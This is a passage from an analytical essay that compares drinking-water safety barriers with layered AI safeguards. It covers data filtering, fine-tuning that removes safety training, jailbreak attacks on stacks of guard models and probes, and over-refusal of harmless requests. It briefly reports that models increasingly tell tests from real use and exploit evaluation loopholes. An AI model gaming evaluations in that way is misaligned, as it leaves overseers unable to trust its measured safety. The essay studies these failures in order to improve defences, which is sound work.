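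The city ran the plant like this for five weeks without telling the province or the health district. Doctors discovered the outbreak, partly because one of them noticed unusually high sales of diarrhoea medicine. On 24 April the director of public works acknowledged the trouble with settling but did not consider it a safety concern. The authorities issued a warning the next day. By the official estimate, 5,800 to 7,100 people became ill, though Health Canada's *Guidelines for Canadian Drinking Water Quality* list only 25 laboratory-confirmed cases. About 50 people went to hospital, and nobody died.

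The province had stopped inspecting water plants in person after a 1993 restructuring, and no inspector had visited this plant since 1991. The province had a warning in September 2000, when tests found coliforms in the pipes and investigators learned that the chlorine residual had been too low at various times for years. Residents had complained that chlorine, which turns dissolved iron and manganese brown, stained their laundry. The regulator asked the city for three studies, including an evaluation of the river plant, but the city had not completed them when the outbreak began. After the outbreak, the province introduced yearly inspections and required suppliers to report equipment failures.

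Officials at Havelock North in New Zealand wrongly assumed that the aquifer supplying the town was confined, meaning that a layer of rock or clay sealed it off from the surface. The Havelock North Drinking Water Inquiry estimated that 5,500 of the town's 14,000 residents became ill in August 2016 and that the outbreak may have contributed to three deaths. Taumata Arowai's later figures are higher. According to RMLA's *Havelock North drinking-water Inquiry* (2017), a summary by an association of environmental lawyers, the bacteria probably came from sheep faeces.

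That assumption affected more than one barrier. The Australian Water Association's *Lessons from NZ's 2016 Havelock North water supply outbreak* explains that national standards let suppliers leave "secure bore water" untreated. Anyone who wrongly believed an aquifer was sealed therefore had less reason to protect the land above it and no duty to treat the water. The NZ Herald reported that the inquiry found the regional council knew too little about the area's disused and uncapped bores, which can let surface water into an aquifer. The district council also had no emergency response plan, though the inquiry judged the authorities generally handled the outbreak well once it began.

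The three outbreaks suggest that common causes are a recurring problem, and a newer review supports this. Hrudey and Hrudey (2019), in *Common themes contributing to recent drinking water disease outbreaks in affluent nations*, found 24 outbreaks in the scientific literature since Walkerton. Their themes include complacency, failure to learn from experience and "chemophobia", the fear of chemicals. Complaints about chlorine preceded the outbreaks at Bramham, Walkerton and North Battleford. AI developers face similar pressure when users complain that a chatbot refuses harmless requests, because users notice wrong refusals but rarely see the harm that a safeguard prevents.

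*Drinking-water safety* (2008), a review of outbreaks over several decades, found that they were often triggered by a sudden change such as heavy rain, melting snow or an alteration to the treatment process. The Milwaukee outbreak involved all three. Barriers that seem independent in ordinary weather may fail together in a storm, when people most need them.

### Surveys that contain only failures

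These surveys include only supplies where people became ill, so, like an inquiry into one outbreak, they cannot show how often barriers fail without causing harm. They also cannot show whether failures tend to coincide.

Suppose 1,000 towns each have two barriers, each barrier fails in 100 of the towns, and an outbreak occurs only where both fail. If failures are independent, both barriers fail in about 10 towns and exactly one fails in about 180. If failures often share a cause, both might fail in 50 towns and exactly one in 100. In either case, every outbreak in a survey would involve two failed barriers. To distinguish the cases, a researcher would need to know about the towns where one barrier failed and nobody became ill.

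The same gap makes it impossible to calculate how much each barrier prevents. Five of the 19 outbreaks (26%) involved missing or inadequate disinfection. If 26% of comparable supplies had the same defect, the survey would be no evidence that disinfection mattered. If only 2% had it, supplies with the defect would have been about 17 times as likely as the others to have an outbreak. The Walkerton Inquiry's remark that outbreaks would be more frequent without multiple barriers is very probably right, but the evidence for it comes from measurements of what filters and disinfectants remove, not from the 19 outbreaks.

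Surveys also miss many outbreaks. NCCEH, a Canadian centre for environmental health, notes that nobody knows how many in Canada go undetected or unreported. Kunz, Lawinger and colleagues explain in *Surveillance of Waterborne Disease Outbreaks Associated with Drinking Water* that agencies in the United States report outbreaks to the federal government voluntarily. If a single small fault tends to cause a mild outbreak, many of the missed outbreaks will involve only one failed barrier, and the surveys will exaggerate how often several fail together.

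Records of AI incidents have the same gap, but a developer can partly fill it by logging each dangerous request that one safeguard missed and another caught. These requests are the equivalent of towns where only one barrier failed.

### Ontario after Walkerton

Studies of reform can include places where nothing went wrong. Ontario's extensive reforms included the Safe Drinking Water Act of 2002, which set rules for treating, testing and monitoring water and made operators accountable. The Clean Water Act of 2006 required local plans to protect the sources of municipal supplies.

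In *Safe Drinking Water 25 Years After Walkerton*, Kwofie reports how the Canadian Environmental Law Association, an advocacy group, rated progress on O'Connor's 121 recommendations. The group counted 65 as complete, 29 as needing improvement, 5 as not started and 3 as no longer applicable. It could not determine the status of the other 19. Several of the unfinished recommendations concern small systems and Indigenous communities.

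The Clean Water Act's mandatory protections don't cover the fifth of the population without a municipal supply. Ontario's Auditor General found that the province still had no effective way to oversee all non-municipal systems, which serve about 3 million people. Kwofie also argues that two laws passed in 2022 and 2023 weaken source protection, partly by letting a minister override local planning rules. The group campaigns for stricter protection, so its ratings may be harsh, but the Auditor General's findings support its concern about small systems.

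Hrudey (2011), in *Safe Drinking Water Policy for Canada*, had reached a similar judgement about the country as a whole. He saw clear progress in some provinces but thought much of Canada lagged behind the leading countries in managing water safety. He also thought small communities in particular needed a system that rewarded competence.

None of this measures illness. Even a long period without a disaster would be weak evidence that the reforms worked, because disasters on Walkerton's scale are rare. If Ontario averaged one every 50 years without reform, it would still have about a 60% chance of avoiding one for 25 years. The province also introduced many changes at once, so a fall in illness would not show which barrier had caused it.

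### Water safety plans in Iceland

Researchers have better data on water safety plans. A supplier with such a plan identifies the hazards from catchment to consumer, ranks them, decides how to control and monitor each, and keeps the plan up to date. The World Health Organization has recommended these plans since 2004. *Measuring the Impacts of Water Safety Plans in the Asia-Pacific Region* reports that suppliers in at least 93 countries have adopted them, but that robust evidence of their benefits is limited.

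Iceland was early to require preventive controls of this kind from water suppliers, by classifying drinking water as food in 1995. About 95% of the country's drinking water is untreated groundwater, so better prevention might have a visible effect that chlorine would hide elsewhere. *Áhrif gæðakerfa vatnsveitna á lýðheilsu* (Gunnarsdóttir, Garðarsson and Sigmundsdóttir, 2014) used monthly diarrhoea records from 18 health centres between 1997 and 2009. At the seven centres where suppliers adopted plans during that period, the median fell from 1.60 to 1.37 cases per 1,000 residents a month, a 14% reduction that is the study's main result. The mean fell by 31%.

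The results for individual centres differ widely. The table puts those with the fewest months of data before the plan first.

| Health centre | Months of data before the plan | Mean monthly cases per 1,000 before | Mean after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 17 | 6.01 | 2.15 | −64% |
| V17 | 21 | 11.19 | 2.59 | −77% |
| V16 | 34 | 5.22 | 2.48 | −52% |
| V1 | 48 | 2.16 | 1.59 | −26% |
| V15 | 53 | 0.84 | 1.02 | +21% |
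| V0 | 68 | 1.12 | 0.84 | −25% |
| V9 | 117 | 2.07 | 1.76 | −15% |

The three centres with the shortest records before the plan had by far the largest falls. Better water is unlikely to explain all of the decline at these centres. Gunnarsdóttir and her colleagues cite studies that attribute between 8.5% and 15% of gastroenteritis to contaminated water supplies, so removing all the contamination would not normally cut cases by 77%. Iceland's disease register started at about the same time as the plans, and recording may have been inconsistent in its first years.

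The researchers checked for this by looking at pneumonia, which does not spread through drinking water. They had pneumonia data for three of the seven centres, including two of those with the largest falls in diarrhoea, and found no correlation between the two illnesses. At V16, pneumonia stayed level while diarrhoea fell by half. This makes a general change in record keeping less likely, but doctors could still have changed how they recorded diarrhoea.

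Cases rose by more than 70% at seven other centres whose suppliers never adopted plans, so a nationwide decline in diarrhoea does not explain the result either. However, most of those suppliers were small, and larger ones had tended to adopt plans first. All 12 waterborne outbreaks recorded in Iceland from 1997 to 2010 occurred at suppliers without a plan, but those suppliers were all small too, which complicates the comparison. The plans probably reduced illness in Iceland, but these data cannot establish precisely by how much.

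### Weaker results in France and Spain

Setty, Kayser and colleagues looked for the same effect in chlorinated supplies at four sites in France and one in Spain (*Water quality, compliance, and health outcomes among utilities implementing Water Safety Plans*). They had health data for three of the sites, each with a nearby comparison area that had no Water Safety Plan.

At the first French site, gastroenteritis rose by 7% after the plan and by 11% in the comparison area, a relative reduction of about 4%. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043), and it was one of four comparisons. With four independent tests, the chance of at least one "significant" result when nothing has changed is nearly one in five. The plan had no detectable effect at the second French site. In Spain, adult cases rose relative to the comparison area, by 59% where the plan covered the whole supply and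 by 74% where it covered only the pipes. The Spanish figures come from hospital records that capture perhaps 1% or 2% of cases, so a single foodborne outbreak could have produced the increase.

Compliance with water standards mostly improved, but the plans were not the only change. The Spanish supplier added reverse osmosis at about the time its plan was certified, mainly to meet new limits on disinfection by-products. At the second French site, bacterial counts and turbidity got worse, possibly because managers kept chlorine low under local pressure to stop using it. Suez, the company behind the supplies, helped to fund the study. Its staff took part in the analysis and the decision to publish, though the paper includes the unfavourable results.

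An earlier survey, *Assessing the costs and benefits of Water Safety Plans*, covered 197 Suez production units. It found better control of hazards that suppliers had overlooked, but compliance rates rarely improved because most of those hazards were unregulated contaminants. A plan may therefore be useful without changing the figures regulators collect. The evidence that plans improve what operators know and do is stronger than the evidence that they prevent illness, especially where the water is already well treated.

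### Do extra barriers make people careless?

A supplier with several barriers may take less care of each one. The Walkerton Inquiry found that outbreaks typically occur in systems run "with more complacency than rigour". In a paper for a National Academies workshop, Steve and Elizabeth Hrudey explained how easily complacency develops when outbreaks are rare. A second barrier can make it worse by hiding faults in the first. If the second catches everything the first lets through, nobody becomes ill, so nobody has an obvious reason to investigate.

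The Spanish site in Setty and colleagues' study shows how this could happen. After the site adopted the plan, turbidity exceeded the operating limits more often in water leaving the sand filters, but the finished water became clearer. Later treatment steps apparently made up for the poorer filtration. The study does not show that anyone had become careless. Operators could see the decline because they had sensors between the barriers, whereas a sensor only at the end would have shown an improvement.

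The usual reply to the objection is that the problem is unmanaged barriers, not multiple ones. North Battleford supports this. The city had filters and chlorine but kept running a plant it knew was not working properly. Its repairs included ultraviolet disinfection, but also sampling points after each bank of filters and written rules for when to shut the plant down. The Icelandic results also offer some support, since a plan is a way of managing barriers and need not add any. But none of these studies measured how carefully people maintained one barrier before and after they gained another, so the size of the effect is unknown.

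An output classifier could hide that an AI model's safety training has weakened. If an update makes the model more likely to give harmful answers and the classifier blocks them all, users will see no difference. The developer will notice only by recording the model's answers before the classifier filters them.

Carelessness cancels the benefit of a second barrier more easily when the two barriers tend to fail together. A single barrier that is down 1% of the time leaves people unprotected 1% of the time. If a second barrier is added and the two fail independently, carelessness would have to raise the downtime of each to 10% before both were down 1% of the time. If half of all breakdowns disable both barriers, raising the downtime of each to about 2% is enough. Carelessness in an organisation that runs both barriers is likely to affect both, as it did at Walkerton.

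## Experiments on single AI safeguards

AI researchers can test a single safeguard by training two models that are identical except for that safeguard, putting the same questions to both, and counting every answer, including the harmless ones that a survey of failures would leave out. This comes close to an experiment that nobody can run on drinking water, which would be to build the same town twice, once with a water filter and once without, and compare how many people fall ill.

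### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data curation in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons.

Their filtering pipeline has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of keywords that another AI model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of the keywords (more than 90% of the total) go straight into the training data. The rest go to a small classifier, which estimates how likely each document is to be dangerous and rejects those above a threshold. The researchers estimate that running the classifier took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

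For most of the training, O'Brien and colleagues used a stricter filter that discarded every document the keywords flagged, 8.42% of the total. In one version, they used the classifier for a shorter final phase that contained more specialist text. In that phase, the keywords flagged 9.36% of all documents and the classifier rejected 4.96%, so it classified nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless.

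The pipeline lets through more dangerous documents than either stage would alone, even though it looks like two barriers in series. It discards a document only if both stages flag it. Documents that the keywords miss never reach the classifier, so the second stage can't back up the first. Its purpose is to save good data and money. If each stage independently missed 10% of dangerous documents, the pipeline would miss 19%. Discarding everything that either stage flagged would cut this to 1%, but would also throw away more harmless text.

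Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. The standard test, WMDP-Bio, asks about harmless facts related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options together, and scored each answer by the probability the model assigned it. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but still scored above chance. Filtering did not lower their scores in other subjects.

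The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the knowledge that had been removed from their training data. They fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment to the weights, on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of scientific text about biological threats. Fine-tuning usually undoes safeguards added after pre-training within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted it more than ten times as long as models with the best of those safeguards.

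That is a strong result against a cheap attack. The models had originally learned from 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack used, and each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. An attacker with more money could continue for much longer. The filtered models also did well on a test of 1,000 questions when the researchers supplied the dangerous information, because each question came with the summary of a paper that contained the answer, and the models could find it there.

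In 2025 the researchers thought this second weakness mattered little, since a person who can find the right paper can also read it. O'Brien (2026) explains on the online forum LessWrong that he has changed his mind. He can program, but AI agents that run his experiments day and night still help him enormously, and he expects the same for attackers who already have the relevant documents. He now worries that the paper gave "a too rosy picture" of filtering. He also notes that Anthropic found similar benefits from filtering, while OpenAI reported negative results that are hard to reconcile with these findings.

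Other work suggests that better filters are possible. Dangerous passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. *DETER* (2026), a study of a related technique, reports that token-level filtering keeps more useful knowledge for the same loss of dangerous knowledge, and still works when some labels are wrong, provided pre-training uses enough computing power.

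### Unsafe pictures from safe examples

Data curation was less effective for an image generator. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on sets of up to about 8 million pictures, varying the share that a classifier had labelled unsafe, for example for violence or nudity. Each model then generated 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from prompts likely to produce unsafe ones.

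| Unsafe share of training pictures | Unsafe output, harmless prompts | Unsafe output, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

Filtering unsafe pictures out of the training data helped, and it did not measurably reduce picture quality. But the model trained with no unsafe pictures still produced an unsafe picture for nearly one in five adversarial prompts. Tests with only harmless prompts would have shown no difference between the four models.

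Mistakes by the filter explain little of this unsafe output. When Friedrich and colleagues used four classifiers and kept only the training pictures that all four accepted, unsafe output over all 10,000 prompts fell from 16.6% to 13.6%. Because the training pictures were AI-generated, the researchers also tried 1.5 million real ones that had passed the original filter, and unsafe output rose to 23.1%.

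A better candidate is the text encoder, which turns a user's words into numbers for the image generator. It had already been trained on other data. Replacing it with an encoder trained to forget unsafe concepts lowered unsafe output to 9.6%. The model therefore had a second source of unsafe content that the picture filter did not cover, like a town that protects its reservoir but also draws from an unprotected well.

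Friedrich and colleagues attribute much of the remaining unsafe content to the image generator itself, which can apparently combine safe elements into an unsafe picture. The size of this effect is uncertain, because they reached their conclusion mainly by ruling out other explanations, and the safer encoder may have kept traces of what it first learned. Still, differences between types of content support their explanation. Nudity and sexual content depended strongly on the training pictures, because a model needs examples to learn what a body looks like. Hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship with the training pictures. A picture can humiliate someone, for example, by combining people and objects that are harmless on their own.

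The comparison with source protection fails here because an image model can combine harmless training images into a harmful one. If *E. coli* is absent from the source and the pipes, it will not form in the water. Disinfection by-products are a closer comparison because they form inside the plant, but engineers know which ingredients to look for and can remove much of the organic matter before they add chlorine. To remove every ingredient of a humiliating picture, a developer would have to remove all images of people from the training data.

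The difference in hazards probably explains why filtering worked so much better in the biology experiment. The biology questions require specific facts, such as which mutations researchers observed in a particular virus, and a small language model cannot work these out from general knowledge, though a more capable model might. One reader of O'Brien's LessWrong posts objected that a model could reconstruct dangerous knowledge from ordinary physics and chemistry, using the same reasoning that makes it useful for other work.

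The evidence on model size is mixed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that Rathi and Radford found filtering hurt performance in the targeted subject more as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters. Friedrich and colleagues tripled the size of their image generator and saw almost no change. The largest models now have trillions of parameters, and we can't infer much about them from either result.

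### What safety training leaves in place

Safety training begins with a model that has already learned whatever curation left in the training data. If the model refuses to answer a question after safety training, it may have lost the knowledge or may only have learned not to reveal it. Fine-tuning can help tell these apart, because a model that has only suppressed the knowledge should recover it quickly, while one that has lost it needs to learn it again from the beginning.

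*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites several studies in which jailbreaks or a few hundred steps of fine-tuning quickly restored a model's suppressed capability at negligible cost. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues, who described fine-tuning as adding a "wrapper" around abilities that stay largely the same.

O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to a model trained on unfiltered data. Circuit breaking goes further than teaching refusals, because it trains the model so that dangerous subjects scramble its internal processing. It worked better than data filtering on the multiple-choice biology test. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of on biology papers. The circuit breaking soon stopped working, and the model answered the biology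 questions again, while the filtered models did not improve. The articles had evidently not taught either kind of model the missing biology, so circuit breaking must have suppressed that knowledge without removing it.

This matters for ordinary customers, because companies routinely fine-tune models on their own documents without intending to remove a safeguard. The damage is hard to predict. In *DataShield* (2026), fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular set of harmless instructions, caused no obvious loss of safety in the model Llama 3 but a severe loss in Qwen 2.5. Removing the riskiest 20% of the examples helped, though a person reading them would often see nothing wrong. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) therefore calculates how each example would shift the model's parameters, instead of relying on its wording, and removes the examples whose effect most resembles that of unsafe answers.

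Fine-tuning can also undo part of what data curation achieved. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their image generators on a small set of attractive pictures that all four classifiers had labelled safe. The share of unsafe output from the model trained without unsafe pictures rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. It remained the safest of the models, but the gap between it and the most contaminated one shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points. The researchers suggest that the extra training made the model better at producing realistic pictures of every kind, including unsafe ones.

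In a water supply, the closest match is lead leaching from pipes rather than contamination entering an uncovered reservoir after treatment, because the fine-tuning data was harmless. The lead is always there, and clean water can release it if the water becomes more acidic, which is why Milwaukee changed its coagulant in 1992. Similarly, a safety-trained model still contains the hazard, and a harmless-looking change can release it. The developer therefore needs to test the model again after every round of fine-tuning, even when the data seems harmless.

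### Stricter classifiers and false alarms

Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks a request or an answer. A lower threshold catches more dangerous cases but also blocks more harmless ones. A catch rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate from the same test. Water operators face a similar choice with chlorine, since a higher dose kills more microbes but produces more by-products.

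When dangerous requests are rare, even a classifier with a low false alarm rate can block more harmless requests than dangerous ones. In Friedrich and colleagues' main tests, the classifier labelled about 1% of pictures from harmless prompts unsafe, which they regard as little more than classifier error. Suppose a chatbot's classifier also wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests and catches 95% of dangerous ones. If it screens 100,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous, it blocks 95 dangerous requests and 999 harmless ones. If only 10 are dangerous, it blocks about 100 harmless requests for every dangerous one it blocks.

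Using several classifiers does not remove the trade-off. Of the pictures that the first classifier accepted, at least one of the other three flagged 14.7%, a majority flagged only 1.0%, and all three flagged 0.1%. Rejecting every picture that any classifier flagged therefore removed more than a million training pictures. When both training sets contained 769,000 pictures, the stricter rule reduced unsafe output only from 15.3% to 13.8%. Friedrich and colleagues used the rule to choose training data, but the same trade-off applies to a system that screens answers.

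Classifiers also differ in what they count as a failure. The four classifiers flagged between 9.2% and 19.3% of one model's pictures as unsafe. Their makers had written different policies and chosen different thresholds, so none of these figures is simply wrong. All four flagged the lowest share for the model trained on no unsafe pictures and higher shares for the more contaminated models. They were much better at comparing models than at measuring how unsafe any one model was.

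Everybody on a water supply drinks roughly the same by-products, but false alarms mainly affect people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as virologists and security engineers. O'Brien reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable flagged parts of his safety research, especially when he analysed how efficiently his processors were running. False alarms are also harder to count. A laboratory can measure by-products in a water sample, whereas a developer knows how many requests it blocked but needs people to review them to find out how many were harmless.

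The amount of computation a classifier uses depends on how much text it processes. In the biology filter, the classifier checked only the documents flagged by keywords, less than a tenth of the total. If the flagged documents were of average length, checking every document would have raised the classifier's computation from under 1% of that used for training to something like 10%. A developer could screen a chatbot's traffic in the same way and save as much computation, but this would have the same weakness, because an attacker who evades the first, simpler check also avoids the second.

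### Kimi K3.1 Pro without its hacking data

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company took the unusual step of removing cyberattack material from the model's training to limit its ability to hack. In a test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

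In the test that Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model receives a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It has three attempts to make the program run code that the model chooses. The programs include the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

The cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, and their real effect may be even smaller. The published scores all fit a test of 21 tasks, with 19 solved by the model without the cuts, 17 with them, 7 by Kimi K3, and 18 (85.7%) by a rival open model from DeepSeek. If the test did have 21 tasks, the model solved only two fewer with the cuts, a difference that could easily be chance.

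The effect was small for two likely reasons. First, Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3 and removed security material only from the later stages of training, so the model had probably already learned a good deal about security. Second, Moonshot kept the general programming tasks. It had found that hacking skill grew along with the rest of the training, even though it had not set out to teach it. Someone who can find and fix a flaw in a program already has much of the skill needed to exploit it. Hacking is more like the humiliating picture than like a fact about a virus, in that the model can put it together from abilities the developer wants to keep.

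Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid extending what freely available models can do, and DeepSeek's model already scored higher. The comparison is still valuable because few developers publish results both with and without a safeguard. O'Brien considers the results weak and worries that headlines about reduced hacking ability will give readers a different impression.

Curating training data matters more for an open-weight model because few other safeguards survive its release. Classifiers and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so anyone who runs the model themselves can leave them out. EleutherAI argues in *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, that suppressing knowledge after training can work only where every user goes through an interface that the developer monitors. Safety training does stay in the weights, but fine-tuning can remove it, and a user may not even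 need to remove it. When the British and American governments' AI testing bodies evaluated Kimi K3, its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks, according to the US standards agency NIST.

Releasing a model's weights is like a water company giving each customer a well instead of a tap. The well keeps whatever protection the ground gives it, but the customer decides whether to add chlorine. Some users of an open-weight model also want the harmful capabilities that correspond to contaminants, and can add them by fine-tuning.

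### Could a safeguard earn a fixed credit?

Water regulators give each treatment process a credit in logs and add up the credits. The experiments on AI safeguards allow a rough version of the same calculation.

| Safeguard | What the test counted | Without it | With it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing unsafe pictures, 1.2% of the training set | Unsafe output, adversarial prompts | 22.8% | 18.3% | 0.10 logs |
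| Removing unsafe pictures, 5% of the training set | Unsafe output, adversarial prompts | 28.2% | 18.3% | 0.19 logs |
| Safer text encoder, no unsafe training pictures | Unsafe output, all prompts | 16.6% | 9.6% | 0.24 logs |
| Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro | Exploits completed | 90.5% | 81.0% | 0.05 logs |

Chlorine receives credit for a reduction of about 4 logs in bacteria. The biology filter, which is not in the table, would probably achieve a larger reduction than anything listed, but its test cannot measure a reduction of several logs because guessing alone scores 25%. The table also leaves out classifiers, which may achieve much larger reductions for the requests they detect.

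The instability of these numbers is a bigger obstacle to fixed credits than their small size. Chlorine can have a credit because the same dose, contact time and temperature kill about the same share of the same organism in any town, whether the water contains a thousand of them or a million. The first two rows of the table describe the same filter, but its log reduction was twice as large when the training set was dirtier, because the unfiltered model then produced more unsafe pictures while the filtered model's rate stayed at 18.3%.

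Miss rates also change with the test. One fine-tuned model in *DataShield* gave harmful answers to 61.75% of the prompts in one standard set and 34.48% in another. No set is consistently the hardest. That model did worse on the first set than on a third, HarmBench, while another model did the opposite. The credit a regulator gave a safeguard would therefore depend on which test the regulator chose.

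A model may also treat a test differently from real use, whereas a pathogen such as *Cryptosporidium* is equally resistant to treatment whether or not it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, warns that safety training and adversarial testing are not robust to a model that only appears to share its developers' aims.

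Institutions are also not ready to set credits for AI safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models, and that rapid technical change has prevented a stable scientific consensus. Water regulators, by contrast, could build on decades of measurements of the same few organisms.

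A conditional credit looks more realistic. Chlorine's credit is also conditional, and an operator who falls short on dose or contact time loses it. An AI credit could apply only to a stated hazard, model version, test and level of attacker effort. For example, the biology filter could receive credit against fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens, but none beyond that or when the user supplies the dangerous documents. The credit would lapse whenever the developer fine-tuned the model again. The two credits would still differ because a water plant operator controls the chlorine dose and contact time, while the attacker controls the length of a fine-tuning attack.

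## Experiments on stacks of AI safeguards

Two studies from 2026 measured whether AI safeguards fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked chatbots protected by up to seven safeguards. Yang tested the checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action it proposes.

### Three questions that sound alike

Alotaibi and Ahmed experimented on two open-weight chatbots from 2023, Vicuna and Llama 2, each with about 7 billion parameters. They used an automated attack to try to elicit each behaviour in a standard set of 100 harmful behaviours, and another AI model to judge whether the attack had succeeded. They ran each attack three times because the outcome depends partly on chance.

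One of the seven safeguards was a guard model, a classifier that reads both prompts and answers. Two probes looked for signs of harm in the chatbot's internal computations, and two filters looked for unusual text. A standing instruction encouraged the chatbot to refuse. The last safeguard ran several slightly altered copies of each prompt and took a vote.

The study separates three questions:

- Can an attacker obtain the same behaviours past each safeguard, using a different prompt for each one?
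- Do two safeguards miss the same prompt?
- What gets through when all the safeguards run together and the attack targets the whole stack?

Suppose one prompt gets a behaviour past a filter, and a different prompt gets it past the guard model. Both safeguards are then vulnerable on that behaviour. But the guard model might block the first prompt and the filter might block the second, in which case they never miss the same prompt. The formula for the joint miss rate therefore requires an answer to the second question, whether both safeguards miss the same prompt. That answer does not settle the third question, because some safeguards change the input that the next one receives.

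### The same correlation with no safeguard

To answer the first question, Alotaibi and Ahmed listed the behaviours that the attack obtained despite each safeguard and correlated the lists. On Vicuna, the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. By themselves, these figures would suggest that the safeguards share weaknesses.

However, two runs of the attack on Vicuna with no safeguard correlated at 0.62 on average. Five of the 21 pairs of safeguards exceeded this baseline, but by at most 0.026, which is less than the spread of the three estimates behind it (0.56 to 0.66). The experiment therefore could not show that any pair's correlation came from the safeguards rather than from the attack obtaining the same behaviours each time. The conclusion stayed the same when one of the researchers relabelled 618 of the answers by hand.

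This does not mean that the safeguards fail independently, which would put the correlations near zero. Attacks on Vicuna succeed often for some behaviours and rarely for others, which creates a correlation whatever safeguard is added. Controlling for each behaviour's difficulty, measured by how often the attack obtained it from the unprotected chatbot, removed 71% of the average correlation among the 15 pairs. A second statistical method attributed 83% to difficulty. The first method gave 34% on Llama 2 and 48% for a different attack on Vicuna, so there is no single figure for the share that difficulty explains.

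Five of the seven safeguards made no measurable difference. The attack obtained 74% of behaviours from unprotected Vicuna, 65% with the voting safeguard and 3% with the guard model. Two safeguards that do nothing will look highly correlated because both leave the chatbot open to the same attacks.

In the test of the second question, one filter and one probe blocked none of the 800 shared prompts. They had a correlation of exactly 1 with each other, but also with the unprotected model. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the unprotected model in every such test.

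A safeguard can block most prompts without adding much protection. On Llama 2, one probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but barely changed which attacks succeeded, because Llama 2 would have refused most of those requests anyway.

The method works poorly on strong safeguards. The guard model blocked nearly everything in the main test, which left too few misses to calculate correlations. Engineers at the potable reuse plant had the same difficulty when a year passed without a critical failure. On Llama 2, which resists attacks better than Vicuna, the three estimates of the baseline were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. The first two runs seemed to confirm the Vicuna results, but the third made the comparison too uncertain to use.

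### What the assembled stack lets through

To answer the third question, the researchers attacked whole stacks of safeguards on Vicuna. They compared the results with a prediction based on the tests of each safeguard alone. The prediction was the share of behaviours that the attack had obtained past every safeguard in the stack in those separate tests.

| Stack on Vicuna | Behaviours obtained | Predicted from separate tests | Obtained past the best single member |
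|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Both filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| One probe and the standing instruction | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| One filter and the voting safeguard | 66% | 59% | 65% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The six-member stack did somewhat better than its strongest member, but far worse than the rate of about 14% expected from multiplying the six separate rates. Each of those rates already includes Vicuna's own refusals, so multiplying them counts the same refusals as six separate barriers.

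Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions among the safeguards, but chance in the attack probably explains part of the gap. If two attacks on unprotected Vicuna each succeed on 74% of behaviours, and their successes have a correlation of 0.62, both succeed on only about 67% of behaviours. The separate tests predicted the same 67% for the two probes, which blocked none of the prompts aimed at them. Whatever the cause, the results support the study's advice to test the assembled stack.

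The evidence of interaction is stronger for harmless requests. Vicuna alone refused 8 of 100 harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones. When each of the seven safeguards was tested separately, 60 of these requests were refused because of at least one safeguard. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had caused Vicuna to refuse. The stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts in a second set.

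These results come from two small, old chatbots and may not hold for current systems. But they show that developers can count seven safeguards, find strong correlations among them, and still learn little about how much protection the stack gives.

### Two judges are worth about one and a third

The safeguards in Yang's study were mostly more competent, so their misses are easier to interpret. They checked actions that an AI agent proposed, such as deleting a database, before the agent could carry them out. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that matched patterns in the action's text. The others were AI judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, that read the action and gave a verdict. Of the 1,119 labelled actions, 560 were dangerous enough to block.

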